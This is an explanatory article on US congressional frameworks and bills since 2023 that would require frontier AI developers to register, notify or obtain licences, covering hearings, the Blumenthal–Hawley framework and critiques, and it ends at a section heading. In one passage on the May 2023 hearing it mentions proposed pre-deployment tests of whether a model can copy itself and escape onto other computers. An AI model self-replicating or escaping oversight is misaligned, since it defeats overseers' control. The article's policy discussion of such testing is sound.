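# Registration of Frontier AI Models in US Congressional Frameworks and Bills since 2023

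## Registration, notification and licensing, and how a federal bill becomes law

Since 2023, members of the United States Congress have proposed that companies building the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models register with a federal office, notify it of certain steps, or obtain a licence from it. These general-purpose systems are called frontier models, and the proposals usually define them by the amount of computing used to train them. The proposals' sponsors worry mainly about severe harms, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or break into the computers that run a power grid. Some proposals are short statements of principle and others are full bills. None had become law by early December 2026.

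### What an office may do with a filing

Registration is a duty to file identifying information with a public authority and keep it current. The filer doesn't need approval before carrying on. For instance, an American hobbyist who buys a drone weighing more than 250 grams gives the Federal Aviation Administration a name and address and marks the drone with the number the agency issues. The agency does not inspect the drone first. Registration gives the government a list of drone owners and their contact details, and a simple offence, flying without a number, with which to charge those who don't register.

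Notification means telling the government about a particular event, either before or after it happens. An employer whose worker dies on the job must tell the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace-safety agency, within eight hours, and the agency may then send an inspector. The Office of Sen. Schiff (2026) described a bill requiring advance notice, the CLEAR Act. Before releasing a new generative model, a developer would have to send the Register of Copyrights a notice with a summary of the copyrighted works used to build it. Advance notice gives officials time to react, but how much they can do depends on what other powers the law gives them.

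A licence is permission that a person needs from an authority before an activity is lawful, and the authority may refuse or withdraw it. For example, a state examines applicants for a driver's licence, can turn them down, and can suspend the licence later. Driving without one is illegal, even for someone who drives well.

A scheme called registration or notification can give officials powers close to those of licensing. Companies whose shares trade publicly in the United States register with the Securities and Exchange Commission. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper on government oversight of advanced models, points out that the Commission can revoke a registration, which effectively ends public trading in the company's stock. A register from which officials can remove a name therefore works much like a licence. Notification also comes close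 to licensing if a developer must give notice, wait ninety days, and stop if officials object. But if an understaffed office does not act, a developer who has given notice may go ahead once the waiting period ends, while a licence applicant must keep waiting.

Several of the congressional texts also require models to be submitted for testing by the government or a private assessor. Officials may receive the results only for information, or they may use them to decide whether to grant a licence.

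### Companies, models and training runs

A law that requires a filing must also specify what the filing covers. Under the drone rules, recreational flyers register once and use the same number for every drone they own, while a business registers each aircraft separately. An AI bill could similarly require registration of the developer or of each model, but there is also a third option that has no equivalent for drones.

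A register of companies is short and changes slowly. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, takes this approach. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the web forum LessWrong, lists registration among the duties of developers that the bill classes as "large". Such a register gives officials a name and a contact, but on its own it doesn't show what the company is currently building.

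Registering each model ties the filing more closely to what might do harm. It also requires drafters to decide when an altered model counts as a new one, because developers keep revising their models after release. Drafters face the same problem when a bill only defines which models it covers. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains that the bill counts the original training run together with any later substantial modification.

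The earliest point at which a government could ask for a filing is the training run, the computing process that sets a model's internal numbers from data and can take months. A filing at the start of a run describes a plan, because nobody yet knows what the finished model will be able to do. Anderljung and colleagues nevertheless give reasons to begin oversight this early. Thieves can take a model, or an insider can leak it, before the developer deploys it (makes it available outside the company). Developers also use models internally and try them out on small groups before general release, which some models may never reach.

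Licences also differ in what they cover. A driver's licence covers a person, while federal drug approval covers a product. Anderljung and colleagues note that a government could license either the AI developer or the activity. A licensed developer might train several models under one licence, but if each release needed its own licence, the developer would have to apply every time.

Most of the texts use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, to decide who is covered, and the usual threshold is 10^26 operations. Developers can estimate this number before training, when the model can't yet be tested, and larger runs have tended to produce more capable models. Anderljung and colleagues proposed compute only as an initial way to pick out models, because with better data or algorithms a smaller run can produce an equally capable model.

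### The 2023 paper *Frontier AI Regulation*

Much of this vocabulary was already in use in 2023, when Anderljung and colleagues published their white paper. Its 24 listed authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as well as academics and policy researchers, though the paper cautions that they do not necessarily agree with every claim in it. Anderljung and colleagues argued that industry self-regulation would probably not be enough and set out three "building blocks" for regulation: a process for writing safety standards, registration and reporting requirements, and a way to make developers comply with the standards.

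The paper proposed registration and reporting to give regulators "visibility". An agency that does not know which companies are training advanced models, or how, is likely to aim its rules at the wrong targets. The paper suggested that governments could consider increasing visibility immediately, while experts were still working out the standards, and that this might also help with harms from existing systems. Because a government file on the most advanced models would interest spies and thieves, the paper advised collecting only what is clearly necessary and letting few officials see it.

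On licensing they were more guarded. Fines and other penalties come after a developer has broken a rule, and a licence has the attraction of working beforehand. The authors considered a licence for wide deployment, on the pattern of drug approval, and a further licence for development. For the second they pointed to two American precedents. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate before anyone may test them. And under the Federal Select Agent Program, most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins must register with the government, follow rules on handling, undergo security assessments and submit to inspections. (The programme speaks of registration, but it asks for far more than a name and address.)

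The paper, however, supports licensing only for the highest-risk AI activities, where evidence suggests a potential for large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate. It says that licensing the models of 2023 could impose a burden out of proportion to their risk. It also warns that early rules might lock in a poor understanding of the technology, that regulators without enough expertise might come to depend on the companies they oversee, and that regulation can entrench the leading companies. The paper's case for a register therefore rests mostly on the government's ignorance, which was easy to establish in 2023, while its case for a licence rests on how dangerous the models are. It gives examples of dangerous capabilities but says it is not clear where to draw the line.

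### From a framework to a signed law

A congressional framework is a short statement of principles that legislators issue to show what they would like a law to do. It has no legal force and contains no statutory text. (A *frontier AI framework* is a developer's own written protocol for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk.) Not every congressional framework leads to a bill, but the one Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King released in April 2024 did. The group built the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act on that framework, according to the Office of Sen. Maggie Hassan's December 2024 announcement, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*.

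A discussion draft goes further by using the language of a statute, section by section, so that lawyers and companies can argue about particular words. No member has formally introduced it, so it has no bill number and is not before a committee. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered it on 4 June. The draft ran to 269 pages, according to the report that ArcaMax carried, and Obernolte said they wanted to hear from experts and the public "before it is formally introduced". Seven weeks later the pair introduced the FRONTIER Act, which put only one part of the draft into legislative form, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight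 bill introduced in House*.

Sponsors sometimes publish an outline of a bill before they have a draft. On 19 November 2026, the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs announced an outline of the SAFE AI Act in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and Don Beyer, one of the sponsors, said they were still seeking input on the text. There was a discussion draft by 4 December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

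A bill formally exists once a member of the House of Representatives or the Senate introduces it. It then receives a number, beginning with H.R. in the House and S. in the Senate, and goes to the committee that handles its subject, a step called referral. Large bills may go to more than one committee. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page records that the House referred H.R. 9925 to both the Committee on Energy and Commerce and the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology on 23 July 2026, the day it was introduced.

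Most bills never get past referral, because committees don't have to take them up and chairs largely control the agenda. Sponsors therefore look for allies on the committee. The AI Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025, and Senator Marsha Blackburn, who chairs one of its subcommittees, joined as a cosponsor in March 2026. *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026) suggested that the bill might now have enough influence behind it to get some kind of hearing, though industry opposition could still stop it.

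A committee that takes up a bill may hold hearings and then a markup, a meeting where members amend the text and vote on whether to send it on. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported one such vote in June 2026, on a separate Obernolte bill that would write the federal AI standards office into law. Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, was pushing in late August for a September markup of that bill.

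A bill that clears committee goes on a calendar, a waiting list that does not guarantee a vote. The majority party's leaders in each chamber decide which bills reach the floor. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer of 2026 and none had reached the House floor. Both chambers pass bills by simple majority, but ending debate on most bills in the Senate takes 60 of its 100 members, so a bill there usually needs votes from both parties. The two chambers must then agree on identical text before the bill goes to the president, who may sign or veto it. Two-thirds of each chamber can override a veto. Sponsors who cannot get a separate vote on a bill sometimes try to attach its text to a larger one that Congress has to pass, such as the annual defence authorisation.

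A bill must complete all of these steps within one Congress, which lasts two years. The 118th Congress ran from January 2023 to January 2025, and the 119th ends in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by the end of a Congress die, and to try again a sponsor must reintroduce the text under a new number and restart at referral. Senator Romney's group introduced S. 5616 on 19 December 2024, about two weeks before the 118th Congress ended, and Congress Docket's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) page lists no action after that day's referral.

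A bill can also lapse after it clears committee. The Commerce Committee reported Senator John Thune's AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, S. 3312, on 18 December 2024, according to the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2024* (2024). The bill reached the Senate calendar as number 723, as The Lobby News' *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2024* (2024) page shows, but lapsed without a floor vote. The newest bill, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, faces similar odds because he announced it on 3 December 2026, in a release that Targeted News Service carried, with only a month of the 119th Congress left. Introducing a bill that late mostly puts a text on record for the next Congress.

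### The main documents, 2023 to 2026

D, R and I in the table stand for Democrat, Republican and independent. The duties in the last three rows follow the descriptions by Hashim and colleagues.

| Document | Date | Sponsors | Type of duty | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework | September 2023 | Blumenthal (D), Hawley (R) | License, register | Framework |
| AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, S. 3312 | 15 November 2023 | Thune (R), Klobuchar (D) and six others | Report and certify; no register | Reported by Senate Commerce Committee, December 2024; died with the 118th Congress |
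| Romney–Reed–Moran–King framework | April 2024 | Romney (R), Reed (D), Moran (R), King (I) | Notify, license | Framework, later the basis of S. 5616 |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, S. 5616 | 19 December 2024 | Romney (R), Reed (D), Moran (R), King (I), Hassan (D) | Notify, with review before deployment | Referral; died with the 118th Congress |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938 | 29 September 2025 | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D); Blackburn (R) from March 2026 | Test | Referral to Senate Commerce Committee |
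| Great American AI Act | June 2026 | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Report, in the part that became H.R. 9925 | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | 23 July 2026 | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D), Houchin (R), Peters (D), Franklin (R), Subramanyam (D) | Register, notify of incidents, outside audit | Referral to two House committees |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline 19 November 2026; draft by 4 December | Jacobs (D), Maloy (R), Beyer (D) | Test, by government | Discussion draft |
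| FRONTIER Act, revised text | By 4 December 2026 | Trahan (D) | Test, by private assessors | Revised text released |
| MONITOR Act | 3 December 2026 | Schiff (D) | License, test by private assessors | Introduction |

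## Licensing and registration in committee hearings, 2023 to 2026

Senators heard arguments for licensing AI developers months before any of them had written a licensing proposal. On 16 May 2023, the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law held the first of a series of hearings on AI. Richard Blumenthal chaired it and Josh Hawley was its senior Republican. The witnesses were OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman; Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a long-standing critic of current AI methods; and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Altman and Marcus wanted a new agency with power over the release of models, while Montgomery wanted rules on how people use AI. Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee, said he couldn't recall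 large companies ever pleading with senators to regulate them.

### An agency that could take a licence away

In his written testimony, Altman asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a threshold of capabilities, as quoted in VICE's *OpenAI Tells Congress the U.S. Should Create AI ‘Licenses’*. This wording left room for registration, a milder requirement than a licence. But in his spoken statement he asked for "licensing and testing", and the senators' questions were about licences.

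Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, said that nobody can simply build a nuclear power plant, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses plants and governs how companies build them. He asked Altman whether AI tools should need a licence too, and Altman said yes. Graham then proposed an agency that could issue a licence and withdraw it, putting a company out of business. Altman agreed that the agency should "clearly" have this power.

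John Kennedy of Louisiana, also a Republican, asked each witness for two or three specific reforms in plain English. Altman proposed an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and enforce safety standards. These would include tests a model has to pass before deployment, such as whether it can copy itself and escape onto other computers. Independent experts would audit the results. Marcus asked for a safety review like the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines, and for an agency that would monitor products after release and could recall them. Kennedy said he wasn't sure he agreed with the review, but he liked the specificity.

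Altman and Marcus both described requiring permission before release, but at different points. Altman's licence depended on what a model could do, and it covered development as well as release. Marcus cared more about how many people a product would reach. Asked about a proposed six-month pause in AI development, he said research should continue and a company might offer a product to a million or even ten million people, but no one should release one to 100 million without outside review. The developer would have to write what he called a safety case, arguing that the benefits outweigh the harms, for qualified scientists outside the company to judge. A very capable model with few users could therefore have needed Altman's licence but not Marcus's review.

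Montgomery instead proposed "precision regulation", in which Congress would define the riskiest uses of AI, such as those affecting elections, and companies working in those areas would have to assess the likely effects, test for bias and disclose information about their data and models. She told Graham that she didn't think a new agency was necessary. When he asked whether companies should need a licence to produce these tools, she said, "some of them, potentially, yes", and tried to return to defining risks. Graham said he could not understand how anyone could think such a transformative technology needed no agency.

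Her position softened as the hearing went on. She had argued that existing regulators could act at once and that waiting for a new one would slow things down. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, objected that those regulators lacked money and many of the legal powers they needed, and she agreed. Later Cory Booker of New Jersey asked whether she could imagine a need for a nimble specialist agency alongside existing rules, much as several federal bodies regulate cars. "Oh, absolutely," she replied. She therefore disagreed with the other two mainly about what should trigger a legal duty, and less about whether government should have AI expertise.

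### Which models, and whether an agency would work

Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, said any licensing law would have to define what it covered, and asked Altman to try drafting a definition aloud. Altman said the easiest test would be the amount of computing that goes into a model, with a threshold the government could adjust, for instance by lowering it as developers found more efficient methods. He preferred a test based on capabilities, though he conceded that it would be harder to write. Pressed for examples, he suggested a model that can manipulate people's behaviour or beliefs, or one that could help create new biological agents. Start-ups, researchers and open-source developers working below the threshold would face lighter rules.

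Altman's two examples would lead to very different laws. Few models can help design a pathogen, but a chatbot doesn't have to be especially advanced to influence what someone believes, and Marcus had already told the subcommittee about research in which chatbots changed their users' views. A licensing law based on the persuasion example might have covered much of the consumer market. A test based on computing power avoids the dispute over which chatbots are persuasive enough to need a license.

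Mazie Hirono of Hawaii could not picture a scheme that would cover such a versatile tool. Altman had suggested that companies should have to label AI-generated images, and she replied that this did not require an entire licensing system. He agreed, and said that licensing was for future systems and "not for what these models are capable of today". This narrowed his proposal considerably, because he had told Graham, without any such limit, that the tools his company was creating should be licensed. Hirono also saw a problem with Montgomery's approach. People can use the same program to write a joke or to spread election fraud, so it would be hard to tell those users apart under a law based on uses.

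Peter Welch of Vermont had already concluded that Congress needed a commission, since he thought lawmakers could never keep pace with technology. He asked the witnesses what could go wrong with one. Altman warned that rules might slow American companies so much that China or another country moved ahead, and that they might place burdens on small firms that only a company like OpenAI could handle. Marcus added the risk of regulatory capture, in which the companies come to control their regulator. He said this might produce a show of oversight that changed little except to keep small competitors out. Montgomery worried that a debate over a future agency would distract from holding companies responsible for harm they were already doing.

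Hawley doubted the whole idea because, he said, agencies usually end up captured by the industries they regulate. He proposed lawsuits instead, asking, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" He suggested that Congress could create a federal right for anyone harmed by generative AI to sue, including in a class action. Altman thought people could already sue his company, though he welcomed clearer laws. Marcus objected that litigation can take a decade or more and that existing law has gaps. For example, it covers individual falsehoods but not someone using AI to produce billions of them. Hawley answered that the threat of a lawsuit is a powerful tool even before any case reaches judgment. That threat can influence a company with assets to lose, but a court still has to wait until someone is harmed.

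Blumenthal, who had been Connecticut's attorney general for 20 years, doubted that a licence would mean much without people able to enforce it. He warned that Congress could create ten new agencies and the companies' scientists would still "run circles around them" if the agencies lacked money and scientific expertise. He said one could think of five failures for every regulatory success. The witnesses endorsed more expertise in government, but nobody at the hearing estimated how many staff an AI licensing office would need or what it would cost.

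### Licences, compulsory tests and recalls

By the subcommittee's hearing on 25 July 2023, Blumenthal had decided that the country needed some kind of regulatory agency. His opening statement, in the July volume of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), lists possible rules, including a "licensing regime for companies that are engaged in high-risk AI development". Four days earlier, the White House had announced voluntary safety commitments by seven AI companies. Blumenthal welcomed them but called them unspecific and unenforceable, and said he wanted the hearing to help write actual laws.

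Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist whose work helped make modern AI possible, proposed licensing "people and organizations". He was the only witness at either hearing to propose licensing individuals. His first concern was who could get access to powerful systems. Licence holders would have standard duties to evaluate and reduce potential harm and to allow independent audits. He wanted an agency and not just a detailed statute because Congress could not know what protections would be needed in one, two or three years, and an agency could write new rules as needed. He said a single agency could also speak for the United States in talks with other countries.

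In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), Anthropic's chief executive proposed that developers put each new model through "a rigorous battery of safety tests" and release it to the public only after it passed. He did not ask for a licence or a register. Developers would also test models at regular points in training, to catch dangerous abilities before going further. He gave priority to national security risks, especially biological ones, because Anthropic's research suggested that within two or three years AI might supply the missing steps in making a biological weapon. He recommended that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) oversee the process.

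Requiring a model to pass a test before it goes on sale comes close to licensing in practice, because whoever marks the test decides whether the company can sell the model. Amodei acknowledged that strict standards might substantially slow AI development and that this could be necessary. The permission he described would apply only to a particular model, so a company could not rely on approval of an earlier one. He told Hawley that he didn't mind whether Congress created a new agency or extended the powers of an existing one, so long as it acted quickly. He wanted restraints in place by 2025 or 2026.

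Amodei also raised the most serious difficulty with his own proposal, that nobody yet knew how to test these systems well. A company could run a test in good faith, find nothing and learn later that the test was poor. He told the subcommittee that without reliable measurement the regulatory machinery would amount to "a rubber stamp", and he therefore asked for public money for research on testing. Blumenthal had heard of one company that used graduate students to look for biological risks, and he suggested legal qualifications for testers. Amodei agreed that expertise should be high but thought it more important that regulators could revise the tests as they learned. His objection applies to any licence that depends on test results. A simple register would avoid the problem, because recording a company's name and address requires no testing.

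Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, supported licensing, outside testing and a national agency, and added a power of recall. If a system broke certain rules, for instance by helping terrorists build biological weapons or by defaming a real person, the government would order it off the market until the developer could show that it would never do so again. Russell expected the threat of recall to make companies spend some of their own money on understanding their systems. By his figures, start-ups pursuing human-level AI were receiving about $10 billion a month, roughly ten times the budget of the National Science Foundation, so no public agency could match it.

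In a discussion of election disinformation, Russell also suggested that governments could license fact-checking organisations and set standards for them. He compared these organisations with the auditors and notaries who keep other markets honest. Such licences would place no requirements on AI developers.

Blumenthal liked the idea of recalls but knew from his years as attorney general that many consumers ignore them. A company can change or shut off a model that stays on its servers, but not the copies other people have downloaded of a model whose weights are public. Amodei told the subcommittee that after an uncontrolled release the developer can no longer monitor use, cut off a user or alter what the model will do. Neither a recall order nor the loss of a licence would retrieve those copies, so the decision before release matters more for open models than for closed ones. Bengio wanted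 the government to define which systems were dangerous enough to need careful evaluation before anyone published them.

### Reporting and registration

The July witnesses agreed more readily on a duty to notify. Blumenthal said that aviation has a public system for reporting accidents and incidents, while an AI company that discovered something alarming could keep it secret. He asked whether the law should require such reports, and all three witnesses nodded. Amodei, asked about the effect on innovation, said he didn't think there was an important trade-off. Russell said officials would need reports before they could order a recall. Unlike a licence, this duty would begin after something had gone wrong, and a company could meet it without delaying a release.

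Registration came up almost in passing, when Blumenthal referred to "our national oversight body doing licensing and registration" while discussing cooperation between countries. Bengio agreed that such a body should work with its foreign counterparts. Neither man explained what a company would register, or whether registration would be a separate duty or a step in getting a licence. Blumenthal and Hawley released a written framework before their next hearing on legislation.

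That hearing took place on 12 September 2023, and Conventus Law reported that it focused on the framework the two senators had released the week before. Miller (2023), in *Transcript*, lists the witnesses as Brad Smith, Microsoft's president; William Dally, chief scientist of the chip designer NVIDIA; and Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University. Akin's *Senate Judiciary Committee Holds Hearing on Oversight of AI* (2023), a law firm's summary, reports that Smith wanted to license a different part of the industry, the cloud infrastructure providers that run the data centres on which developers train and operate models. He also proposed that businesses should have to attest to their own compliance in order to bid for federal contracts.

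A cloud licence could give the government a check on developers it had never heard of, because they would still need to rent computers. Data centre owners, including Microsoft, would also help oversee their customers. Self-attestation is much less demanding, since the contractor vouches for itself and no official has to approve a model.

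## The 2023 Blumenthal–Hawley framework and registration as part of a licence

Blumenthal and Hawley announced their one-page framework on 8 September 2023. Blumenthal called it "the first tough, comprehensive legislative blueprint for real, enforceable AI protections", according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington. Witnesses had proposed licences, compulsory tests and recalls to the two senators, who chose licensing. It is the first of five headings in the copy that Blumenthal's office published, and the text under it requires registration of both companies and information about models.

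### The licensing paragraph

A company would have to register with an "independent oversight body" if it develops "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, or models for "high-risk situations", such as facial recognition. The senators combined Altman's capability test with Montgomery's focus on uses. In 2023 very few companies could build a model like GPT-4, but many sold facial recognition, so the use test could have covered far more companies. The framework defines neither category and sets no compute threshold. A developer may not know that its model is being used in a high-risk situation, because customers decide where to use it.

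A licence would require "the registration of information about AI models", but the senators did not specify what information. The framework would separately require developers to tell users and business customers about a model's training data, limitations, accuracy and safety, and the register might have held similar information. The law review article *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) found that AI registration proposals generally sought details of a model's architecture, size, training process and training data.

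To get a licence, a developer would also have to maintain four programmes, which the framework names but does not describe. Risk management normally means finding out what could go wrong and deciding who will deal with it. Pre-deployment testing means examining a model before outsiders can use it. Data governance covers where training data comes from and how the company handles it, and adverse incident reporting covers failures after release.

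The framework's condition is that a developer runs these programmes. In July, Amodei had asked for the stricter condition that each new model pass its safety tests before release. A company that tested thoroughly and got alarming results would still meet the framework's condition as written. The senators may have intended bad results to block a licence, but they did not say so.

### The oversight body and the other four headings

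The oversight body could audit "companies seeking licenses". The paragraph doesn't mention audits of companies that already hold one, although a developer's practices can deteriorate after approval. The body would cooperate with other enforcers, and Congress would consider giving state attorneys general concurrent authority, so a state could bring a case under the same law without waiting for the federal body. Blumenthal and Hawley had both been state attorneys general, and at the 12 September hearing Blumenthal spoke of their "deep and abiding affection" for that office's enforcement powers, according to the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*.

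The body would also report on technological developments and AI's economic effects, including effects on jobs. Its staff would be subject to strict conflict-of-interest rules to limit capture and the "revolving door" between regulators and the companies they regulate. These rules partly address Hawley's objection in May that industries usually capture their agencies. The framework does not specify a budget, staff size or method of appointment.

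Its other headings cover a wide range of AI policy:

- **Legal accountability:** The oversight body and private individuals could take AI companies to court over harms such as privacy breaches and civil rights violations, and Congress would clarify that Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what users post, does not cover AI.
- **National security:** Export controls and sanctions would limit the transfer of advanced models and hardware to China, Russia and other adversaries.
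- **Transparency:** Developers would disclose essential facts about their models, users would learn when they are dealing with AI, and the oversight body would run a public database of models and incidents.
- **Consumers and children:** People would get notice when AI makes decisions about them, a right to human review and control over their personal data, with strict limits on generative AI involving children.

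The public database is one reason to have a register. Officials who receive two incident reports need to know whether both concern the same model and which developer to contact. Guha and colleagues point out that a register identifies the models and their developers.

### A register, a licence or both

The paragraph doesn't explain how the requirement that companies register relates to the "licensing requirements" that follow. Guha and colleagues cite two American precedents that show how differently Congress could have written the framework into law.

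Companies that make or export weapons must register with the State Department. Registration tells the department who is in the business but doesn't permit exports, which require a licence that companies generally must register to get. Pesticide registration is itself an approval, which the Environmental Protection Agency decides by weighing a product's costs and benefits. If Congress had followed the weapons approach, the government could have had a list of AI developers within months, even if it took years to agree on licensing standards. Under the pesticide approach, it would have had no register until officials were ready to judge applications.

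Commentators also disagreed about what the licence would permit. WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023) reported that only licensed companies could work on models like GPT-4, which implies a licence to develop. Reason's *Harsh AI Regulation From Congress Imperils Innovation* (2023) described a "license to deploy". Guha and colleagues thought companies would register the development of a model and need a licence to deploy it. The Center for AI Safety's *The Landscape of US AI Legislation* described licences for the AI systems themselves. Blumenthal told the September hearing that the licences were for "companies engaged in the high-risk AI development", which suggests that companies would hold the licences and that the licences would cover training.

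### A company about to train a model like GPT-4

Suppose a company plans to begin a training run in January, finish a model about as capable as GPT-4 by June, and then release it. The table shows how the framework would apply to the company at each stage.

| Step | What the framework provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Registering | A duty to register, since GPT-4 is the framework's own example | The deadline, and whether a company that is only planning a model already counts as "developing" one |
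| Filing | "Information about AI models" | Which information, who may see it and when to update it |
| Training | No rule | Whether the company may start without a licence |
| Applying | The four programmes | How good each must be, and whether test results matter |
| Audit | Power to audit applicants | How long an audit may last and who pays |
| Decision | No rule | The deadline, grounds for refusal and any appeal |
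| Release | Testing beforehand | Whether publishing the model weights needs separate permission |
| Updating the model | No rule | When a changed model needs a new licence |
| Reporting an incident | A reporting programme and a public database | How fast to report, and whether the body can suspend the licence |
| Never filing | No specific penalty | What happens to the company |

The missing rule on training would matter most to this company. If the licence covers development, the company has to wait for it before starting the training run, and officials must judge the company's procedures because there is no model to test. If the licence covers only release, officials can examine the finished model, but the company has to pay for the whole run without knowing whether it can sell the result.

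Without a deadline, the company can't plan its release either. Guha and colleagues cite the Food and Drug Administration's reviews of new medicines, which took a median of 2.8 years between 1986 and 1992, and 10.1 months for standard applications in 2018. Researchers suspected, however, that the faster reviews relied on weaker evidence. At the 2018 pace, a model ready at the start of June would reach customers the following April. By then the company would probably have a newer version, and the framework does not say whether that version would need its own licence.

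The same agency has explored a partial solution for medical devices that use AI, in which a manufacturer describes certain future changes in advance and the original approval covers them. Guha and colleagues doubt that the agency's approach and timetable would suit frontier models, which have no single task to be tested on.

The framework never mentions open-weight models, although both senators had written to Meta in June 2023 about the leak of its LLaMA model. VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat* quoted Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who considered the letter a threat to open-source AI. The framework's heading on national security might have restricted open models indirectly, because anyone who posts model weights online also makes them available in China and Russia. The senators' later testing bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial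 Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), expressly counts an open-source release as deployment.

### Supporters and critics

In *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023), the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, endorsed the licence and asked Congress for specific criteria for high-risk systems. The oversight body would adjust these criteria as developers learned to get more capability from the same amount of computing. Licensing officials would examine a developer's technical safeguards, its information security and the model's dangerous capabilities, such as writing malicious software or designing biological weapons. The group also proposed a hardware register, to which buyers and sellers of the most powerful AI chips would report each change of ownership.

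It also proposed a fast-track exemption for models that clearly pose no catastrophic risk, such as those used for fraud detection and self-driving vehicles. This would have changed the framework's scope considerably. Even facial recognition, which the senators gave as an example of a high-risk use, might have qualified, because it can lead to a wrongful arrest but is unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

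The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University was open to licensing. Its executive director had told a House committee in June 2023 that the country might need a new body to license AI software. In its response to the framework, CSET said that licensing firms properly would first require definitions of safety, responsibility and harm, and it offered its work on a database of AI incidents as a starting point. This is practical because past failures give officials something concrete to write rules about. But such a database can't include kinds of harm that have not happened yet, and these were the Center for AI Policy's main worry.

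Critics mostly objected that a licence would protect the companies that already led the market. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued that large firms can afford to deal with a licensing office and influence its requirements, while start-ups might sell themselves to a bigger company to avoid the cost. The magazine found this ironic because some of the sponsors had vocally criticised concentration in the technology industry, and it preferred to see how far existing laws could go. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* compared a licence to a "golden ticket" and argued from experience with radio spectrum that licensing could not be the main solution. Guha and colleagues found support for the worry in research on other industries, where licensing can raise costs and keep competitors out.

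Hawley had anticipated this objection two months before the framework appeared. In Axios' *Battle brewing over AI licensing* (2023), he said he didn't want a "hugely onerous regime" that only the major companies could satisfy, and described something closer to disclosure, with some guardrails to meet before getting the licence. Blumenthal told Axios that companies with fewer resources would have a way to comply, but he didn't describe it. Hawley's approach would reduce the burden on small firms, but it would also remove much of what distinguishes a licence from registration. If any developer can get a licence by disclosing information and having the right programmes on paper, officials have little basis for stopping a dangerous model.

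At the September hearing, Blumenthal responded to those who thought existing law was enough. He said the country already had laws on airline and drug safety, yet nobody would argue that it therefore needed none for cars or medical devices. This fairly answers the claim that general laws make specific ones unnecessary, but it does not show that the specific law should require a licence. Carmakers, for example, certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards.

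Even the simpler duty to register would have needed enforcement. Sponsors of clinical trials must record their results in a federal database, but Guha and colleagues report that almost 55 per cent of a sample of trials had broken the reporting rules. Officials had avoided imposing penalties, which could reach thousands of dollars a day. Guha and colleagues also cite evidence that hedge funds misreported less once they had to register. An AI register might similarly have improved companies' record-keeping, but the trial database suggests that many companies would have filed late or not at all without enforcement.

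### The promised bill

Blumenthal hoped to have a "detailed legislative proposal" ready by the end of 2023, Inside Privacy reported. At the September 2023 hearing he repeated that timetable, said the senators had "no pride of authorship" and invited criticism from any side. They never introduced the bill. At a hearing on 17 September 2024, a year after the framework's release, Blumenthal was still calling it a "draft framework" and asking witnesses how to strengthen it, according to Tech Policy Press's transcript. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told him that an independent oversight organisation and compulsory transparency would be important steps.

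The two senators instead introduced separate bills. They already had one on Section 230 and AI, and in July 2025 they introduced another on the personal data that companies use for training, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). Their testing bill, S. 2938, followed in September 2025. It does not require a licence, but the U.S. Senate text would have the Secretary of Energy recommend licensing requirements to Congress. In September 2026 they pressed congressional leaders for a vote on S. 2938, according to Solender (2026), *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

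## The 2024 Romney framework and its bill, from licence to 90-day review

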